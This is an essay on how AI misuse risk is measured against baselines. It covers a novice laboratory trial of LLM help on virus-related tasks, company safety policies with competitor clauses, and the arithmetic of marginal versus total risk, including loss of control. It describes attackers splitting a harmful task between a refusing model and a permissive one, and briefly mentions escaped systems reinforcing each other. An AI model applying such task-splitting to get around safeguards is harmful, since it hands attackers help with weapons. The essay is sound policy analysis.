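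GPT-4 is long out of date, but it was among the best models of 2023. The baseline in Anthropic's footnote includes that year's models, but the one in OpenAI's threshold doesn't. If GPT-4 added as little as this trial suggests, the two baselines are nearly the same for biology despite their different dates. This evidence is weak because the trial was small and tested only written answers.

### Novices in a laboratory

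By June 2025, OpenAI expected its upcoming models to reach the high-risk level for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. A week after that report, the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* began testing whether AI helps novices do the physical work, which earlier public studies had mostly left out.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

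All participants had four hours of training in using LLMs before an independent statistician assigned them to groups, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The 77 people in the LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The 76 in the control group had search engines, videos, databases and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post in them.

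The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the LLM group if LLMs made no difference.

| Outcome | LLM group | Internet group | Ratio | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
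| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The main result is that few people in either group finished, four in the LLM group and five in the control group. Two more successes in the LLM group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the results are consistent with a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. The top of that range is just over 10 points above the control group, so this trial couldn't settle whether to strengthen safeguards under a policy that required it when 10 more people in 100 succeed.

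Even a fixed baseline has to be measured, since experts misjudged what people could do with ordinary tools. The trial's organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, while subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates actually observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as took part. The novices were, however, better at growing cells without AI than the organisers expected.

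The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from LLMs. The LLM group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the organisers tracked. Those 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones. After the trial, the organisers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

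The models often made mistakes in the DNA assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people with LLMs became less convinced that they did. People who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image. Users with more practice might have got more out of the same models.

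The results also contrast with those of Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who found that LLMs made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems they could solve at a computer. The two studies measured different skills. Because the thresholds concern what people can actually make, the trial is more relevant, though its estimate is less precise.

### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

Companies can't wait for a large trial of every model, so they rely on other evidence and often err on the side of caution. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

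In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons of known kinds. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

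These two judgements are compatible because the thresholds concern different attackers. A model can greatly help someone with an undergraduate degree without being able to replace one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. If Anthropic decides that a later model has crossed the higher threshold, it plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses and to share with policymakers its findings on the most worrying routes to such weapons.

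### Control groups in a world full of AI

Trials like these are getting harder to run because AI is now built into ordinary search engines and much of the web. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported using AI tools to study, in at most a quarter of the sessions. Leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. If 5% of a control group did as well as people with AI, the measured difference would shrink by only 5%, so the reported AI use is far too small to explain the trial's main result. AI-written web pages are a bigger worry because nobody knows how many the control group read.

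The control group matched California's baseline better than OpenAI's. Its members used the 2025 web without LLMs, and that web included four years of papers and videos that didn't exist in 2021. If those resources helped, the models' uplift over 2021 tools is larger than the trial could measure.

Researchers could reuse an old control group instead of recruiting a new one and keeping AI away from it. For example, the 6.6% from 2025 could serve as the baseline for a trial of 2027 models. But participants would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups, so a difference in results might come from the participants, the laboratory or the coaching rather than from AI. Reusing old controls seems reasonable for detecting a very large effect, such as a rise from 7% to 50%, but unreliable for detecting a small one.

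### Old dates

A baseline of 2021 also becomes less like the real world every year. Laboratory equipment gets cheaper and scientists publish new methods, and a comparison with 2021 credits all of this to the AI model. In the table of baselines, 10 people succeed with the tools of 2021 and 13 with today's public sources. The uplift of 16 therefore has two parts:

uplift over 2021 tools = gain from other technology + gain from AI = 3 + 13

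A trial with a third group could measure both parts, if researchers could recreate the tools of 2021 for it. Without such a trial, a company could cross OpenAI's threshold partly because of progress it didn't contribute to. This error is fairly harmless in a safety policy, since an attacker can use the new equipment as well as the model. California's baseline is better for estimating AI's share of the danger.

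Defences change over the years too, and neither baseline measures them.

### What a null result covers

A finding of little uplift applies only to the models, people and tasks tested. The laboratory trial's organisers warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They had GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks, and the best models are now far ahead of it. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and better models were already in use by then.

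If novices had done far better with the models of mid-2025, people could reasonably expect later, stronger models to help at least as much. A null result doesn't support a similar prediction about later models, so it can't justify leaving safeguards off a new one. It does limit what anyone can claim about the old models. According to the pooled estimate, the LLMs of mid-2025 probably made novices at most about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, which is hard to reconcile with predictions that they would turn amateurs into experts.

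### Weights that nobody can recall

Open-weight models raise the hardest objection to answer. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take back the copies, so a baseline without that model no longer describes the real world. A company that compares its own model with what was available in 2021 may be guarding against help that attackers can already download.

If published weights counted as part of the baseline, a company could lower the measured risk of its next model by publishing the weights of its last one. A release also can't be undone, so its full danger should be measured beforehand. A level of ability doesn't become safe when the leading models move past it. SB 53 applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but the California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier,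 may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

The objection is still right about some decisions. Suppose 10 people in 100 succeed with the tools of 2021, 22 with an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 26 with a company's new model. The company can prevent at most 4 of the 16 additional successes by withholding its new model. A government deciding how much to spend on detecting and treating disease has to plan for all 26 successes.

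## Danger measured against what is already available

The argument for using existing models as the baseline is that a company controls only its own model, so it should judge a release by the difference it makes. If attackers can already get equal help elsewhere, withholding the model hardly affects them but deprives everyone else of its benefits.

This approach compares the world with the release to the same world without it. Rivals' models exist in both cases, so their contribution to the danger cancels out. The argument can fail if the help available elsewhere is not equal to what the new model offers, or if judging each release separately is a poor way to control a danger that many companies create together.

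### The debate on open-weight models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this comparison into a procedure. They designed it for the debate on open-weight models, where a list of harmful things a model can do proves little if a search engine or a closed model can do them too. The analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
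2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps can lead to opposite conclusions for different harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. The cyber judgement is now out of date, since anyone can download Kimi K3, which once completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

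For many kinds of misuse, they concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also weighed marginal risks in a July 2024 report on open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

Thin evidence doesn't settle whether to publish a model's weights. People who think developers should be free to publish unless harm is proven will read it as permission, while people concerned that published weights can't be recalled will want more evidence first. The framework shows what evidence is missing, but it can't determine who has to supply it.

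### How Anthropic's policy on rivals changed

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, compared the risk of misuse with a baseline without large language models, so the availability of rival chatbots couldn't make Anthropic's own model look safer. Williams and colleagues describe one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

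In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception. If another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this footnote made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers had taken the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

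Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, moved this reasoning from a footnote to the introduction. It describes a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

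Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons when it announced the new policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A slower laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. The company therefore had a weak case to put to governments and rivals. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

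Williams and Freund explain that the rewrite also changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguards already in place. The change matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, because uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the stronger safeguards and is now a reason to stay at the lower level.

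Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still in force on December 2. It contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The commitments refer to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
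| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company also makes a much weaker promise to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

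### Reporting both kinds of risk

In exchange for this freedom, Anthropic commits to disclosing more. It promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own marginal contribution is small. It must disclose more still if it concludes that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by what other developers are doing. In that case, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

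Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve these risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management, must also approve the report. The extra approval makes the marginal-risk argument harder to use, although the company's own governing bodies still decide whether to accept it.

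The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered both kinds of risk. It defined absolute risk unusually, as the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The actual total depends on what other developers do, so a careful company in a careless industry could report a low absolute risk while the real danger was high. The definition is still useful because it stops a company from excusing its own practices by pointing at worse ones.

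In that February report, Anthropic judged the risk low or very low in all four categories it covered, so it didn't need to rely on its rivals' behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report again covered both absolute and marginal risk.

Williams and Freund were negative about the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. If Anthropic had kept its old promise along with the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest statement of the constraints, but they doubt that publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptably high, and then deploying anyway, would get the same public reaction as a pause.

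### What other companies count as available

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, including Anthropic, referred to competitors' models explicitly or implicitly. The table shows the other five organisations' frameworks as they stood then.

| Company | What the model is compared with | How the comparison matters |
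| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Another developer's model that has reached a threshold without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | It may change its recommended level of security |
| Meta | The world without "this particular model" | A model is critical only if the threat scenario would not otherwise occur |
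| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | It considers the uplift beyond these |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | A model must provide material uplift beyond these to reach the threshold |

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The company must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has released, or is developing, such a system without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust its own safeguards if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it acknowledges the change publicly, and if its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. It must publish information to support that last claim. OpenAI's planned rewrite of its framework may change these conditions.

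The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but that minimum may be very low. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's score 90 while a rival's score 20. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival. Preventing a large drop therefore depends mostly on the requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, which is also the hardest to check.

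Meta's wording sets a much higher bar, because a model crosses the critical threshold only if it is "uniquely enabling", meaning the threat scenario would not occur without it. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, neither is uniquely enabling. A model that raises an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 26% might not qualify either, because some attackers would have succeeded anyway. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

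Microsoft names open-weight models as a point of comparison. These trail the best proprietary models by some months, so a frontier Microsoft model should still show some uplift. Amazon's "existing tools" may or may not include other companies' AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights, but is unclear about whether they can do so for other safeguards.

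### When a rival's model is not a substitute

Before relying on one of these clauses, a company has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A rival's system card may report different tests or exaggerated results, and the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues therefore expect companies to overestimate what rivals' models can do and underestimate rivals' safeguards. Both errors make relaxing a company's own safeguards seem safer than it is, and commercial pressure gives companies another reason to relax them.

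A rival's open-weight model is easier to judge than a closed one because testers can run it themselves. The developer of a closed model can also tighten its safeguards at any time, which would leave a company that had relaxed its own with the weaker safeguards.

Even if the company gets all this right, and the rival's model is equally capable and has no safeguards, misuse stays constant only under three further conditions, according to Williams and colleagues. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

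Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, but only A has safeguards, which for simplicity never fail. Of 1,000 people who attempt a harmful task, 10% would succeed without AI and 26% with help from either model. Only 60% know that B's model would help them, and 80% of those can get it running, so 480 people use it.

| Situation | Successes in 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| A keeps its safeguards | 480 × 0.26 + 520 × 0.10 ≈ 177 |
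| A removes them, and using both models adds nothing | 1,000 × 0.26 = 260 |
| A removes them, and using both models raises success to 30% | 480 × 0.30 + 520 × 0.26 ≈ 279 |

A's decision adds 83 successes, or 102 if the models complement each other, even though a simple comparison of the two models would put its marginal risk at zero. The number of added successes approaches zero only as nearly all attackers learn to find and use B's model. Skilled attackers have probably done so already, but a novice may use whichever chatbot is already on their phone. Switching from a closed chatbot to an open-weight model can be especially hard, because users may have to find suitable hardware and set the model up.

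Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, even when one of them has good safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes attackers who split a harmful task into parts. They give the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but openly malicious parts to a weaker model that doesn't. Testing each model alone or comparing the two would miss this danger.

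### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about substitutes assumes that someone is looking for help with a harmful task. People don't look for bad medical advice or a chatbot that worsens a delusion, so it doesn't matter that another company's model already does the same. The harm depends mostly on how many people use each model.

Suppose B has 100 million users and weak safeguards, which lead to five serious accidents per million users a year. A has 400 million users and stronger safeguards, with one accident per million. Together they cause 900 accidents a year. If A relaxes its safeguards to B's level, its own accidents rise from 400 to 2,000 and the total rises to 2,500, even though A is then no more dangerous per user than B already was.

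For loss of control, each system is a separate chance of disaster. If n developers each run an independent risk p, the total is

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second developer adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much risk as it would create alone, so the first developer's recklessness hardly excuses the second's. When each risk is large, the second developer adds much less than it would alone.

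| Risk from each developer | Total risk with five developers | Added by the fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 10% | 41% | 6.6 points |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 99.999% | 0.009 points |

In the last row, the fifth developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of about one in ten thousand while running a project that is 90% likely to end in disaster. Marginal risk is a very poor warning signal because it can be smallest where total risk is highest.

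Critics of marginal-risk reasoning sometimes divide the total risk by the number of frontier developers, perhaps three to ten. They argue that even a tenth of a serious chance of human extinction is far too much for one company to impose. Dividing the risk this way works reasonably well when each company's risk is small and independent of the others, but defenders can reply that it overstates what the last company adds when disaster is already likely.

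If every developer makes this reply, part of the total risk is attributed to no one. Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of building a very powerful system. The first such system determines what happens to everyone, and any such system has a 20% chance of being disastrous. The risk is 10% with one developer, 15% with two and 17.5% with all three. Each of the three can say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.5 points. Together these contributions account for 7.5 points of the risk, leaving 10 points unaccounted for.

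All three could remove the 17.5% by agreeing to stop. If each would rather nobody built the system, and goes ahead only because it expects the others to, a credible assurance that the others will stop could be enough to make it stop too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by continuing even if the other stops. Real developers probably face some of both, since the first to succeed might expect large profits.

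The risks may not be independent either. If all developers use the same training methods and the danger comes from a flaw in those methods, two systems may fail together or not at all. Two 1% risks that always occur together still make a combined risk of 1%, so the second developer adds no risk. But another competitor can make everyone hurry, which raises p for all of them. Williams and colleagues warn that escaped systems might also share code or strengthen each other's harmful behaviour, in which case the combined danger could be greater than the formula gives.

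### Small steps and a large total

An accurate estimate of marginal risk can still lead to a bad outcome if companies apply it one release at a time. Suppose a model needs strong safeguards only if it adds more than 5 successes in 100 to what the best existing model allows. In the earlier series of four models, each adds 4, so none needs strong safeguards, even though successes rise from 10 to 26. If companies compared each model with the original 10 instead, the second would already need them, because it brings successes to 18.

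A company can also comply by splitting an improvement into smaller releases. An 8-point improvement would break the rule as one release but not as two 4-point releases, even in the same month. The limit also applies to each company separately. If ten companies each add a tenth of a point a month to the chance of some disaster, each addition looks trivial, but together they add about 12 points in a year.

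*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can seem to add little risk while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. Williams and colleagues note that the Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep".

The problem is worse because small increases are hard to detect. To have the usual 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise from 10% to 26%, a trial needs about 90 people in each group. For a rise from 22% to 26%, it needs about 1,800 in each. Trials that large would be very expensive, so a company that compares its model with the previous one will usually find no significant difference. If it treats that as evidence of no added risk, it can pass nearly every model, including ones that would clearly fail against an older baseline.

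### The race to the least careful developer

When companies use their competitors as the baseline, the least careful company can lower the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues distinguish a sudden fall in standards, where one company drops its safeguards and several others follow, from a slow one, where each makes a small concession that seems reasonable at the time. The slow fall may be harder to stop because no single decision stands out.

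Different clauses can also reinforce one another. When Meta decides how to release models below its critical threshold, it weighs their benefits as well as their risks. This is sensible, but it may lead Meta to publish a model with fewer safeguards than other companies would choose. Those companies can then count Meta's model as already available and relax their own safeguards, even though none of them accepted Meta's judgement about the benefits.

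Companies have commercial reasons not to relax their safeguards. Customers and employees may prefer a company with a good safety record, and a company that already has safeguards is better prepared for regulation. Relaxing them also carries legal risk, because a company that has recognised a danger and protected people against it can hardly tell a court later that the danger was unforeseeable.

Tort law, which governs compensation for harm, has also dealt with cases in which no one party's conduct was necessary for the harm. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Under the usual "but-for" test, which makes a defendant liable only if the harm would not have happened without their conduct, all five might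 escape liability. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold each owner liable.

The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion about ethics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shooter made the victim worse off. Parfit argued that each still acts wrongly, because together they cause the death. He concluded that people should consider the effects of what they do together as well as the effects of each act alone.

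Neither case proves that a company should always ignore its rivals. A court decides who should pay after the harm has happened, while a company has to decide what to do next. A precaution that changes nothing may waste money that could have paid for a useful one. But the company would need to show that its precaution changes nothing, which is hard for the reasons above. It would also need to have tried to get its rivals to act, since the excuse depends on their failure to act.

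Other industries compare new systems with old ones without rewarding carelessness. The European transport rule GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", takes the existing state of the art as its baseline, so it generally becomes stricter over time as the state of the art improves. Similarly, a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline reduce maintenance because a competitor had more crashes. An AI clause that uses the weakest comparable rival as its baseline can instead make the standard looser.

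Virus research is a closer parallel. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more adds relatively little danger, while work on a new virus adds a new one. This is a fair use of marginal risk, but each laboratory still operates under strict rules, whatever the others do. Few people would accept a laboratory with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, or about 11% over a year, just because another laboratory was equally careless.

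### Whether rivals' models were coming anyway

Marginal-risk analysis takes competitors' models as given, even though AI companies influence one another. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report discusses several ways the company speeds up others. Competitors train models on Claude's outputs without permission, other developers use Claude in their own work, research ideas spread, and commercial success attracts investment. Mowshowitz adds that competitors push harder when they fall behind.

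If so, a company may be comparing its new model with rivals that it helped to create. Suppose 22 people in 100 succeed with a rival's model and 26 succeed with the company's new one, so the marginal risk is 4 in 100. If only 18 would have succeeded with the rival's model had it not copied the company's previous release, the company's two releases have together added 8 in 100, and judging only the latest release would miss half of that.

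The influence can also be good, and Anthropic's case for its own existence relies on that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

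Like the claim that one more model adds little risk, this is a claim about marginal effects, but its baseline is a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The history of safety frameworks offers mixed evidence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which supports Amodei. But Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own in February and April 2025. The timing doesn't prove that they copied the clause, but it would be odd if they copied only the good parts of Anthropic's policy.

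Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. If a rival's public models are about as capable as the ones Anthropic is withholding, simple marginal reasoning suggests that the pause does little to limit attackers. The pause makes more sense if Anthropic's unreleased models are well ahead, or if the company hopes others will follow. Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable.

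### Limiting the total

The easiest remedy is for companies to name their baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends this, along with more openness about the factors behind a risk estimate. Outsiders can check a result like "four more successes in 100 than with the best model available in June" and add it to later ones, which they can't do with "no significant uplift".

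Companies could also report the increase over a fixed baseline next to the increase over current models. For the fourth model in the series, the two figures would be 16 and 4, so regulators could see how far the danger has grown as well as what the newest model adds. Anthropic's risk reports already describe both kinds of risk in words, though its definition of absolute risk doesn't give the real total.

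Reporting doesn't stop the total from rising, but a limit on the combined increase over a fixed baseline could. If the limit were 5 extra successes in 100, the first model would use up 4, and the second could add only 1. The second developer would need safeguards strong enough to prevent most of the successes its model would otherwise add. This seems unfair, since the second model may be no more dangerous than the first, so a regulator might instead require both developers to share the reduction. A limit on the increase per year would be easier to introduce and would remove the advantage of splitting one large release into several small ones, but the total would keep growing.

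A company can't enforce such a limit alone, because it can't see inside its competitors' models or make them add safeguards. Anthropic says in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would include testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on the speed of development.

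Until then, companies can at least compare themselves with the most careful developer. Anthropic, for example, has promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard, and Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise.

Limiting new models can't undo the risk added by weights already published. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For risks from published weights, most of that reduction would have to come from better defences.

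## Which systems matter in practice

Anyone who wants to limit the total danger from AI, or forecast its effect on jobs, has to decide which systems to measure. The most capable model may have no users outside the company that built it, and the models most people use may be much weaker. Capabilities also spread, so one that only a single laboratory has today may affect everyone in a year.

### Five dates for one capability

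A capability has at least five dates worth recording:

1. A company first reaches it internally.
2. The company sells it to customers.
3. An open-weight model matches it.
4. A model that runs on cheap hardware matches it.
5. People use it routinely.

OpenAI's o1 is old enough to show all five. It was an early "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. Such models have since driven most of the progress at the frontier. Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since they appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way.

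| Stage for o1's level of ability | Date | Event | Days since OpenAI published o1's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached inside a company | By September 12, 2024 | OpenAI publishes o1's scores but releases only a preview | 0 |
| On sale | December 5, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | 84 |
| Matched by an open-weight model | January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 130 |
| Runnable on cheap hardware | July 29, 2025 | Alibaba releases a version of Qwen3 that fits on one gaming card | 320 |
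| In routine use | From August 7, 2025 | OpenAI builds reasoning into ChatGPT's default model | 329 |

Most of these dates are debatable. OpenAI must have had o1 for some time before publishing its scores, so the internal date is earlier. The January 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, but "rivalling" is a loose standard. In Epoch AI's data, the Qwen3 model beat o1 by 53 to 52 on one general index and came slightly behind on the other three measures, including a set of graduate-level science questions on which it scored 71% to o1's 75%.

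The start of routine use is the hardest date to determine. For months, ChatGPT subscribers could pick a reasoning model from a menu, but few did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in August 2025 that 7% of Plus subscribers and less than 1% of free users had been using one on a given day. Within days of the default changing, those shares rose to 24% and 7%. Someone who counts a capability as routine only when half of users rely on it would choose a later date.

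The gaps also vary from one capability to the next. OpenAI announced the stronger o3 on December 20, 2024 and began selling it nearly four months later, on April 16, 2025. In Epoch AI's table of index scores, the first open-weight model to score higher was Kimi K2.5, on January 27, 2026, 286 days after o3 went on sale. But a Qwen3 model had come within 1.5 points, well inside the margin of error, after 100 days. Open models therefore took about three months or about nine to catch up with o3, depending on what counts as a match.

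People may not use a model even if it is a clear match. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement at its release. That is surely an exaggeration, but they see a real change since R1. By August 2026, they considered GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

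### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread without the leaders losing their lead. Their model has two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, f_h converts that money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the same money buys more performance every year.

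Their figures for image recognition show how quickly this can happen. The computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and every nine months better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given accuracy. Together these cut costs about 3.6-fold a year, so a $1,000 training run would cost about $6 four years later. The actual cost of reaching 93% accuracy on a standard image test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

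Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given level of performance the access effect, because it lets more developers reach a level that only the richest could afford before. They call the rise in performance that a given sum can buy the performance effect. This also lets the leaders move on to something new while others catch up.

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today, costs keep falling 3.6-fold a year, and no developer changes its budget.

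| Developer | Training budget | Years until it can afford the capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large AI company | $1 billion | 0 |
| Smaller company | $10 million | 3.6 |
| Individual or small group | $100,000 | 7.2 |

By the time the smaller company reaches that point, the large company can spend $1 billion on a training run that would cost $100 billion today. In reality, the leaders have also raised their budgets. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies also increasingly keep their best algorithms secret, which slows everyone else's progress.

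Most people never train a model. They buy access to one or download its weights, and Pilz and colleagues add both routes as exceptions to their basic model. In the example, a group with $100,000 would wait seven years to train its own model, but it can download one as soon as a richer developer publishes the weights. A developer that sells access instead can still monitor the model's use and block misuse.

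The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled app with a fixed set of commands, which gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. Many everyday uses of chatbots are probably close to a ceiling too, so the newest model makes little difference to them. But when people compete directly, as in trading or a lawsuit, a small lead can still decide who wins.

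Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, but they note an exception for specialised biology models. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. If a narrow tool of that size turned out to be dangerous, far more developers could build it, and a regulator watching only the largest training runs would miss it.

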